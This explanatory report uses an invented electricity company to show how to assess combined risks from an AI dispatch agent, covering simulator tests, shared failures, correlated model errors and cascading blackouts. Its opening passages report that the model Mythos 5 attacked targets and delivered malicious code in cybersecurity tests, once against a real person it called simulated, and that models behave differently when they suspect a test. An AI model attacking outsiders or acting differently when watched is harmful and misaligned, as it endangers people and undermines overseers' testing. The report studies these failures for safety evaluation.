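This matters to anyone who tests an AI system by interviewing it. The electricity company might ask its agent whether it should ever recommend cutting power to a hospital and get an excellent answer, then find that the agent behaves differently four hours into a storm.

The researchers also added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack. With this section and all sixteen clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays, far fewer than 25 out of 25. With so few replays, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers did not report a test of the instruction without the clarifications, so we don't know whether it would have worked as well alone.

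The replays also didn't vary the two conditions that had made the incident possible. The filters were off in every replay, and the internet was always simulated. The replays are good evidence about how the model treats information, but they can't show how much risk the filters would have removed, with or without internet access.

A second set of tests suggests that the effect of better tools might depend on the model, though nobody has measured this yet. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 varied cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles.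 If these were the real reasons, better tools might make little difference to Claude Opus 5 but a large difference to the other three, even though GPT-5.5's rate was 0%. A tester could check this by running each model with and without the obstacles.

### A simulator test for the electricity company

The company mainly wants to know whether the staff cut makes the agent more dangerous. In the earlier illustration, the simulator result was four points above the prediction, less than the ten-point difference that would matter. But if the company tested 100 disturbances in each condition, chance alone makes that four-point difference uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the company couldn't rule out an interaction large enough to matter.

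To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point departure, the test needs about 336 disturbances in each of the four conditions, or 1,344 in total. At ten minutes each, they would take 224 hours in the simulator. Detecting a four-point departure would take about 8,400 disturbances in total, which is probably more simulator time than the result would justify.

The company can include the data centre and the intruders without adding disturbances by spreading the same 1,344 over all sixteen combinations, 84 in each. Every disturbance then contributes to the estimate for every pair, so the estimate for the agent and the staff cut is about as precise as before, averaged over the other two changes. Testing only half the combinations (a half-fraction) would save little here, because the effort goes into running the disturbances and the simulator is easy to reset. It would save more for an ecologist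 who has to build and maintain every tank.

The test could go like this:

1. **Screen the agent without people.** Suppose it has ten yes-or-no settings, such as whether it sees weather forecasts or remembers earlier shifts. Run the six combinations of a covering array 24 times each on recorded situations. If a combination produces dangerous advice, change one setting at a time until the cause is clear.
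2. **Prepare the sixteen conditions.** Remove a third of the experienced operators from each crew for the staff cut, add sudden swings in demand for the data centre, and feed false readings to a sealed copy of the control software for the intruders.
3. **Run the crews in random order.** Otherwise practice or tiredness could look like an effect of whichever condition comes last. Give each disturbance to different crews under different conditions, so that nobody sees the same one twice.
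4. **Allow for differences between crews.** If one crew is unusually good, its 200 disturbances say less than 200 spread over ten crews. The figure of 1,344 is therefore a minimum.
5. **Compare the results with the recorded prediction, then repeat any surprise.** Four changes have eleven possible interactions. If none were real, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would still be about 43%.
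6. **Let the agent advise silently beside the real control room.** Operators don't see its advice, and the company compares it with what they did.

This design is poor at detecting interactions among three changes. To learn whether the data centre changes the interaction between the agent and the staff cut, the company would need another four times the data to detect an effect of the same size. With less data, it can test whether operators cope well enough when all four changes are in place, as they will be from September, by adding runs under those conditions.

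### What the simulator cannot show

The simulator measures the share of disturbances that operators mishandle. To estimate the yearly risk of a serious blackout, the company also needs to know how often disturbances happen and what share of the mishandled ones lead to serious blackouts. It has little experience of either with the data centre running.

A test that lasts a few weeks will also miss slow changes in people. Operators who check every recommendation in March may stop by November because the agent is nearly always right. Skills fade without practice, and good recruits may avoid a control room where software seems to make the decisions. The company could retest the same crews every few months, but by then it will have made the staff cut and can no longer compare them with crews that kept their experienced members. Attackers will adapt too, and the simulator includes only the attacks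 its designers thought of.

Operators know when they are in a simulator, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. AI models also increasingly recognise tests, which can distort results in either direction. A model may take risks it would avoid in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, or be unusually careful if it suspects someone is testing its behaviour. In the 100-scenario tests, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment. Newer Claude models attacked much less but suspected such a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

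The worst case for a joint test is a model that recognises some test conditions more easily than others. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues found that factors such as goal conflict and human review changed how often Claude 4.5 models said they suspected a test, in some cases doubling the odds. Suppose the company's agent believes ordinary disturbances are real but suspects a test when a storm, an intruder and a sudden swing in demand coincide. It would then be most careful in the condition where the company most needs to see how it normally behaves, and a dangerous interaction could look harmless.

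The company can reduce this problem by building its scenarios from real records, and by checking whether the agent mentions a test in its reasoning more often in some conditions than in others. It can also compare the simulator results with the agent's silent advice on real shifts. The company should take dangerous actions in the simulator seriously even if the agent calls the situation artificial in its reasoning. AISI's researchers recommend this to all testers, because Mythos 5 also called its target simulated when the target was a real person.

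## Causes and dependencies that the changes share

In its simulator test, the electricity company assumes that the AI provider's service is running, the sensors work and the crew has power. If one of these fails, several safeguards can fail at once, even if the changes have no other effect on one another. The assessor can find most such shared causes without a simulator by comparing contracts, network diagrams and the separate assessments.

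### Finding what the changes share

The company could search in four steps:

1. Copy out every safeguard on which each separate assessment relies.
2. For each safeguard, list what has to work for it to work: the AI model and its version, the provider's servers, the power supply, the data and the people. Ask suppliers the same about their own products, since two brands may run on one model.
3. Mark everything that appears under more than one safeguard.
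4. Switch each marked item off in a drill and see what stops.

The invented company's list might look like this:

| Shared item | What relies on it |
|---|---|
| The provider's model and servers | The dispatch agent and the alarm monitor |
| Grid sensors | The agent, the monitor and the operators' screens |
| The control building's backup battery | The screens, the network link and the radio to repair crews |
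| The night crew | Checking the agent's advice, answering alarms and running the grid by hand after an intrusion |

Some suppliers won't disclose which AI model they use. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade the independence of AI systems that audit other AI systems, and one of its rules is that "unknown is not independent". The company can apply the same rule by assuming that an undisclosed model is the one it already uses.

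The list also shows where separate assessments have counted the same safeguard twice. Suppose the agent's assessment counts the monitor's alarm and the operator who responds to it as two protections against bad advice. Each fails 1 time in 100, so the assessment multiplies the two rates and reports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But the operator can't respond to an alarm that never sounded, so the protection fails if either one fails, which happens about 1 time in 50.

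### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose there are two safeguards, A and B, and either is enough to prevent an accident. Each fails 1 time in 100, like the two attack filters described earlier. They fail together 1 time in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 time in 100 if B always fails when A does.

With failure rates a and b, and no other information, an assessor can be sure only that

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

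The chance that both safeguards fail together is at most the failure rate of the better one. In this case it could be as low as zero, because the two might fail on different occasions. Safeguards with opposite weaknesses can therefore fail together less often than independent ones.

Reliability engineers often estimate where in this range a system lies with the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. Beta (β) is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from causes that disable all the safeguards together. The rest of the failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then

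P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, as for the filters, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 1 in 925. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind changes the result very little:

| β | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
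| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Safeguards protect less when they can fail from the same cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety techniques share ways of failing. If five techniques each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, all five fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If 10% of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all five (a "beta" of 10%), they all fail together about 1 time in 1,000. With only two such techniques, even a beta of 1% doubles the chance that both fail.

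### Where beta comes from

Nuclear engineers estimate beta from operating records. Plants report failures of equipment such as diesel generators, pumps and valves, and analysts work out which failures had a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake. If 10 out of 200 generator failures had a shared cause, beta is about 5%. Shared failures are rare at any one plant, so several countries pool their records through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Beta is typically about 1% to 10%. Analysts still need judgment, because a cause that disabled two pumps at one plant may be impossible at another.

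AI has no comparable record. Companies don't report failures of AI safeguards in a common format, and they rarely count how many times a safeguard worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. A provider may also replace a model within months, whereas a diesel generator stays much the same for decades. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore assume a beta of 90% for an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it checks. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, try values from 0 to 100% in a study of three AI agents. Assuming values is a reasonable way to see how much beta matters, but a company shouldn't present an assumed figure to its board as a measurement.

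### From single reactors to whole sites

For decades, most nuclear risk assessments covered one reactor at a time and assumed that its neighbours were safe. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and the same staff had to deal with all of them. Regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency then put much more effort into assessing whole sites.

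A whole-site assessment reports risk per site, so a site with six reactors no longer looks as safe as a site with one. It also includes accidents that involve several reactors at once, which the older method left out. A rare early example is a 1983 study of two reactors under construction at Seabrook in New Hampshire. It estimated the yearly chance of core damage at roughly 1 in 4,300 for each reactor and 1 in 31,000 for both together. If the reactors had been independent, the chance for both would have been about 1 in 19 million. The estimates imply that about one in seven core-damage accidents at a given reactor would also involve the other.

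### How often language models make the same mistakes

The electricity company could try to lower beta by moving its alarm monitor to another developer's model. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and several experiments suggest that models from different developers often don't.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The overlap can be larger on specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question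 wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then

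effective number of independent votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 between the models, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The fact that some questions are harder for everyone explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so questions that are easy for people and hard for models would not count as difficult.

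Correlations between pairs of safeguards also don't show how often all of them fail together. If each pair among three safeguards fails together once in 1,000 cases, all three might fail in those same cases, or they might never all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, about twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models were never all wrong. But when Chen removed the answer options from a set of these questions, the models in the comparison were all wrong on 10 of 79. A control-room agent doesn't choose from a list of options, so the higher figures are probably more relevant.

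Among the best models, using a different provider may do little to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between frontier models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. A company could use a smaller open-weight model as a monitor, but that model may make more mistakes of its own.

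The chance that both models are wrong depends on their error rates, a and b, as well as the correlation:

P(both wrong) = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

If the agent and its monitor are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 4.2% of cases. With a monitor that is wrong 15% of the time but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.26 with the agent's, both are wrong in 4.3% of cases, so the company gains nothing from the lower correlation.

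Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in November. They paired 15 open models and estimated from the models' internal activity whether each accepted a set of true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the internal activity another way, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

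They also describe a check that works when nobody knows the right answer. The company could give both models the claims "line 4 is overloaded" and "line 4 is not overloaded". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly accepted the same false claim. The check misses cases in which both models confidently accept only the false claim, so it gives a minimum for shared error. A model trained to be consistent could pass it and still be wrong just as often.

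### A shared model in finance

Diversification protects a bank with thousands of borrowers because most of them get into trouble for unrelated reasons, so the bank can absorb some defaults. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that this protection fails when many institutions use AI agents built on the same general-purpose foundation model. They work at the Federal Reserve but don't write on its behalf, and they call the monograph preliminary.

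Suppose each of 100 banks uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance per year of making a costly mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agents make one in the same year is less than 1 in 10 million. If the agents all use the same model and every mistake comes from a flaw in that model, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 agents make the mistake in the same year. Adding more banks that use the same model doesn't reduce that chance.

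Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that regulators have to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their case against relying on diversification is strong, but their conclusion about monitoring depends on the assumption that reviewers can't stop an irreversible action in time. That may hold for a trade that takes milliseconds but not for a payment that a bank can delay for an hour. Their numbers are illustrative and don't establish how large the shared risk is in practice. Banks may give the same model different data and instructions, which could make some of its mistakes less likely to coincide.

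### When data centres left the grid together

Power grids have already had failures of this kind. On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The line's equipment automatically tried to reconnect it several times, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection worked correctly. But about 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres that had switched to their own backup power.

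*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why many data centres stopped drawing power from the grid at the same time. The report is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. It found that many of the centres had a control scheme that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

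*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the lost demand came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, and that no single point lost more than 85 megawatts. The scheme made sense for each data centre because it protected the computers. Someone who assessed the connections one by one could have concluded that the grid would lose at most 85 megawatts. Similar settings and the same disturbance were enough to make the centres fail together, even without a common owner or supplier.

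The grid withstood the loss that evening. Planners had long prepared for big power stations to fail suddenly, but not for so many customers to disconnect at once. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in the same area on February 17, 2025, and one of about 3,800 megawatts, its largest ever, on July 22, 2026. The 2026 loss came in two waves, because the first disconnections raised the voltage and caused more data centres to disconnect. NERC has also published a review of similar disconnections in Texas, as Henry notes in *Large Load Risk*.

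In September, PJM (2026) proposed requiring data centres to stay connected through routine faults. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first set of mandatory standards was due by the end of 2026, but PJM expected the requirements for staying connected to follow only in 2027.

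### What the electricity company should change

The invented company should ask its new 300-megawatt customer how many voltage dips will make it disconnect from the grid, and compare the answer with its existing customers' settings. If smaller data centres using 200 megawatts in total have the same settings, one fault could disconnect 500 megawatts of demand.

The assessor also has to reconsider the combination of data centre and intruders, which the company had dropped partly because a device limits how fast the centre's demand can change. That device may not help if the centre disconnects itself, and an intruder who can disturb the grid's voltage might cause it to disconnect without reaching its computers.

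Suppose that 1,000 situations a year could lead to an accident if the agent and the alarm monitor both get them wrong, and that each gets 1 in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would fail together about once in ten years. With a beta of 10%, they would fail together about once a year, and with 50%, about five times a year. Nobody knows the real beta for two systems on the same model, but the company's separate assessments in effect assumed it was zero.

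The cheapest improvement may be an alarm that uses no AI, only a simple rule that sounds a warning whenever a line reaches 95% of its limit. The model's mistakes can't affect this alarm, but it still depends on the sensors, so the company could give it a few of its own.

### The case for a shared supplier

Sharing a dependency can also make a system safer. At Fukushima, one air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the tsunami, and workers used it to power reactor 5 as well. Neither reactor melted down. Similarly, a large AI provider might have better security than several small ones, and hundreds of engineers who can repair a fault within an hour.

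The beta-factor model can account for this argument. Suppose both of the company's systems run on a large provider's model, each fails 1 time in 1,000, and half of the failures are shared. The systems then fail together about 1 time in 2,000. If the company instead uses systems from two smaller suppliers, each failing 1 time in 50 with 5% of failures shared, the systems fail together about 1 time in 735. The shared supplier is the safer choice, even though its beta is ten times as high.

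The answer may be different for a whole region. If every power company chooses the same provider, they could all lose their monitors on the same night, and none could lend the others staff or equipment. Nagaraj and Lee add that a widely used model is a more attractive target, because the attacker's reward can grow with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same. Any improvement in security has to outweigh this extra attention from attackers.

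The company could settle much of this with incident records if suppliers shared them. It needs to know how often each supplier's systems fail, how long repairs take, what share of failures disables both systems, and how many other customers lose service at the same time. It can measure shared mistakes itself by replaying dangerous situations to each possible pair of models. If a pair has no joint failures in 3,000 representative situations, the company can be about 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 situations. Running that many is feasible for software, but the company can't learn from replays how often a provider's servers will go down or how an attacker would exploit a flaw that both models have.

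## Tracing failures that spread from one system to another

In a cascade, parts fail one after another rather than from a shared cause, because each failure takes away something the next part needs or gives it more work than it can handle. An assessor can trace the sequence on a map of dependencies and look for places to interrupt it. Some cascades leave people hours to act, but the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was over within about 90 seconds.

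### Drawing a dependency map

When the Galaxy 4 satellite failed in 1998, most American pagers lost service. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) use this as an example of the links between infrastructures, which they sort into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. Petit and Lewis (2016) explain how the kinds differ in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*. Physical links carry resources such as electricity or water. Digital links ("cyber" in the original) carry data. Geographic links exist because two things are in the same place. Organisational links ("logical" in the original) run through people's decisions, rules and contracts.

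The invented electricity company has links of all four kinds:

| Link | Example | How long the dependent part lasts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Mobile-phone masts run on the company's electricity | Four hours, on batteries |
| Digital | The company controls its substations over the mobile network | No time, though crews can switch by hand |
| Geographic | A power line and the masts' data cable cross a river on the same bridge | No time, if a flood destroys the bridge |
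| Organisational | A contractor supplies half the repair crews but serves a neighbouring company first | Until a storm hits both companies |

To draw and use the map, the assessor can take these steps:

1. List the components, including those that other organisations own.
2. Ask what each component needs to keep working. Draw an arrow to it from each of those things and label the kind of link.
3. Write on each arrow how long the component can last without the link and what could replace it.
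4. Switch off one component. Mark everything that stops as a result, and when. Then mark whatever those losses stop, and continue until nothing new fails.
5. Start again from a different component.

Suppose a storm blacks out a town at noon, and the town's phone masts have batteries that last four hours. If the power company restores power by four o'clock, the masts stay on. If it takes longer, the masts fail, and the company loses remote control of its substations and phone contact with its crews. It then needs the masts to restore power quickly, but the masts need power to work. A map of these dependencies without times would show the loop, but not that the company has four hours to avoid it.

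Petit and Lewis complain that most analyses concentrate on physical and digital links and group organisational ones under the catch-all "human factors". This matters for the electricity company because its staff cut would not appear on a map of wires and cables, although it affects how quickly the company can do almost everything else. They also note that existing tools mostly predict the first round of failures, while later rounds are still hard to predict.

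### When the surviving parts take on the load

Failures can spread by overload. Suppose four identical lines bring power into the company's main city, and each can carry 500 megawatts. The city uses 1,400 megawatts, so each line carries 350. If one fails, the other three carry about 467 each and keep working. When the 300-megawatt data centre opens, each line carries 425, which is still within its limit. But if one fails now, the other three must carry about 567 each. They overload and disconnect too, and the city loses power.

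In general, n identical lines can survive the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of its limit. For four lines that is 75%, but the data centre has raised the load to 85%. Grid planners routinely check what happens if any one line fails, so they would notice this problem. Checking every combination of several failures is much harder.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated the same process in large networks. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, so a node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Each node can handle somewhat more than its initial load:

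capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

where α (alpha) is the spare capacity. The researchers remove one node, find the new shortest paths, and remove every node whose load now exceeds its capacity. They repeat this until no node is overloaded.

In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes carried far more traffic than the rest, removing one of the busiest affected more than 60% of the nodes, even with 20% spare capacity. Removing a random node usually did little. In networks where every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even with only 5% spare capacity. This suggests that an assessor should look first for parts that carry an unusually large share of the load.

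After one part of a system fails, the next to fail may be far away. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) uses a version of the same model in which links fail instead of nodes, and gives an example where the overloaded links are a long way from the one that failed first. An assessor who checks only a component's neighbours could miss these links.

### How well network models describe real grids

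Electricity divides among all the available routes according to Kirchhoff's circuit laws, rather than following only the shortest path. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters by simulating failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. For each failure or attack, they calculated the size of the blackout in a model that approximates real power flows, along with two measures based only on the network's shape, or topology.

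One of the shape measures was connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a point in the network can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.477, so it accounted for about 23% of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% still caused very large blackouts.

Which substations most needed protection also depended on the measure. The most dangerous attack was on the substations with the most links when judged by connectivity loss, but on those that carried the most power when judged by blackout size. Removing ten of the substations that carried the most power led to an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten chosen at random and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. The 5% result contradicts the claim in an earlier topological study that attacks on lightly loaded substations could do disproportionate damage.

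Hines and colleagues found that topological measures and blackout sizes followed similar trends on average, so they do not dismiss maps. The company can reasonably use a map to look for possible paths, but it needs a power-flow model to estimate how far a failure would travel along them. Even a power-flow model may not be enough, because the one in this study treated voltage as constant, a common simplification, and so could not have predicted a cascade driven by rising voltage.

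### When two networks need each other

Failure can also spread without any overload if parts of one network can't work without parts of another. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two large random networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each component in one network has a partner in the other, and the two depend on each other. A component fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main connected cluster of its own network.

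Suppose components have four links on average within their own network, and an accident destroys half of the power grid. The model's equations give this sequence:

| Stage | What fails | Share of components still working |
|---|---|---|
| Initial damage | Half of the power grid, and its partners in the communication network | 50% |
| 1 | Parts of the power grid that the damage has cut off | 40% |
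| 2 | Their partners, and the parts of the communication network that these losses cut off | 25% |
| 3 | More of the power grid, for the same reasons | 13% |
| 4 | Everything else | Almost none |

If the power grid had not depended on the other network, the damage would have stopped at 40%.

The equations also show why the collapse is sudden. Let p be the share of components that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links, and S the share that still works at the end. In a random network, the chance that a component has no link to the working cluster is e^(−kS). For a single network,

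S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

With two interdependent networks, a component and its partner both need a link to the working cluster in their own network, so

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

When S is small, the term in brackets is about kS, so the first equation becomes S ≈ pkS. A small working cluster can therefore sustain itself as long as p is above 1/k, and it shrinks gradually to nothing as p falls to that level. In the second equation, squaring that term makes the right-hand side far smaller than S when S is small, so a small cluster can't sustain itself. The networks collapse abruptly once p falls below about 2.4554/k, and just before that point a share of 1.2564/k is still working.

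With k = 4, a single network falls apart when fewer than 25% of its components survive the initial damage. Two interdependent networks collapse when fewer than 61% survive. Even if the pair weakens gradually, its working share drops from 31% to almost zero at that point.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few hubs with many links, which help a single network resist random damage, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

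In this deliberately harsh model, every component depends on exactly one partner, has no substitute for it, and stops the moment that partner stops. But the electricity company's substations keep delivering power when the mobile network fails, and the masts have batteries, so the 61% figure is not an estimate for any real grid. The model is useful in practice as a warning about links with no backup and no delay, which the assessor can find on the map.

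### Why some connections reduce risk

Connections between networks can also help contain failures. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) used a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand represent load. Grains land on random nodes, and a node that gets too many passes them to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. The researchers connected two networks of 2,000 nodes and varied how many nodes had a link to the other network.

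Raising the share of nodes linked to the other network from 0.1% to about 7.5% cut the chance of a very large cascade in either network by about 70%, because each network could pass some of its excess load to the other. Beyond that point the chance rose again. The extra connections let cascades spread in from the other network, and they increased the total load the system could hold, which made large cascades larger. The biggest cascades across both networks grew as the researchers added connections, so two companies that connect to protect themselves can increase the risk to the region.

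The best number of connections also differed between networks when one had more capacity than the other. The smaller network did best with links at about 5% of its nodes, and the larger one at about 30%. Companies running two such networks would disagree about whether to build the next line. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that the sand in their model doesn't obey the laws of electricity, so these percentages don't show how many lines a real company should build.

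The two models reach different conclusions because a link in the sandpile model lets a neighbour take some of the load, while a link in the model of mutual dependence means that a component fails without its partner. An assessor therefore learns little about risk by counting connections, and should mark on each arrow whether the link provides help or something the receiving system cannot work without.

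*Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (2017) models two networks in which a failed line passes its load to lines in both. *Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (2015) uses a similar model and describes two possible outcomes. Both networks may collapse at the same load, or the collapse of the first may cause a jump in failures in the second, which survives until the load rises further. In the second case, an assessor who records only that the second network survived would miss how much weaker it has become.

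### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, more than 50 million people lost power. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Grid operators control voltage partly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power brings the voltage down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events from the panel's 472-page report:

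| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power on the grid oscillated twice. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and so absorbed less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation |
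| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing another 928 megawatts began to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. As in the load-shifting models, each failure put more stress on the parts that were left. But the lines were carrying less power than before, which also raises voltage, so an assessor looking for overloaded lines would have found nothing wrong.

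The panel found that several weaknesses combined to cause the collapse and that none would have caused it alone, Power Magazine reports. Spain allowed voltages up to 435 kilovolts, but some plants were required to stay connected only up to that level. Other plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Operators had to manually connect the reactors that absorb reactive power, and about 42% of that capacity was still unconnected at 12:32.

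Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation, worked as designed but couldn't stop the cascade. Its designers had planned for falling frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage. Adding inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid either, according to passages from the final report in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. A safeguard can therefore work as designed and still fail to stop a kind of cascade its designers didn't expect.

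One barrier did work. As heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* explains, automatic disconnection from the rest of Europe's grid kept the blackout from spreading. Elsewhere on the continent, the grid was disturbed only in a small area of southern France.

The recovery showed that the power and communications systems depended on each other. Voice communications failed at some local grid operators and power plants, which slowed restoration, and several attempts to restart regions from within failed. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public networks, and realistic restart tests every three years.

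Official accounts differ partly because they have different purposes. ENTSO-E's panel looked for technical causes and explicitly did not assign liability. A lack of cooperation by some organisations in Spain also weakened its conclusions, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator was more critical of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, faulting its coordination and warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

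The same loop can start with customers instead of power plants, as it did with the data centres in the eastern United States in July 2026.

### Cascades through AI systems

Researchers have so far described cascades between AI systems mainly through scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) built a taxonomy from earlier research and two scenarios of their own, one about an electricity grid and the other about welfare. Their graphical notation, which is similar to a dependency map, distinguishes between people, predictable software and unpredictable software. Dashed arrows mark feedback, where a later event changes an earlier process.

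Darius and colleagues treat feedback that only reinforces itself as a potential source of systemic risk. For the electricity grid, they consider trading agents that follow one another, agents that keep prices high without an agreement, chaotic markets, and agents that develop their own ways of communicating.

The welfare scenario shows how an error might pass between systems. One agent wrongly labels a person as a high fraud risk. Other agencies' agents receive the label and treat their agreement as confirmation, although they are repeating the same judgment. The person avoids applying for benefits, and officials interpret the drop in applications as a drop in need and cut the budget. The network of agents is invented, but SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was real, and the authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods. The scenario shows a plausible path, but it can't show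 how often anything like this would happen.

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, want auditors to examine how effects cascade through a system, because most audits test either the underlying model or the finished application and miss what happens in between. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and another model writes a response to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though each component worked roughly as its designers intended.

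Neumann and Singh argue that testing the finished chatbot would reveal the same problem but not how it came about, so the auditor couldn't tell who should fix it. The model's provider, the company that built the chatbot and the user each control some components and usually can't see the others. This is a good argument for tracing the failures that a test of the whole application finds, but a weaker one for auditing every possible combination of components, which would quickly become too expensive.

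AI agents also make mapping harder because they can choose their tools while they work, so the links may differ from one task to the next. The electricity company could limit its agent to a fixed list of tools. The map would then cover every link the agent could use, and the company's logs would show which ones it used.

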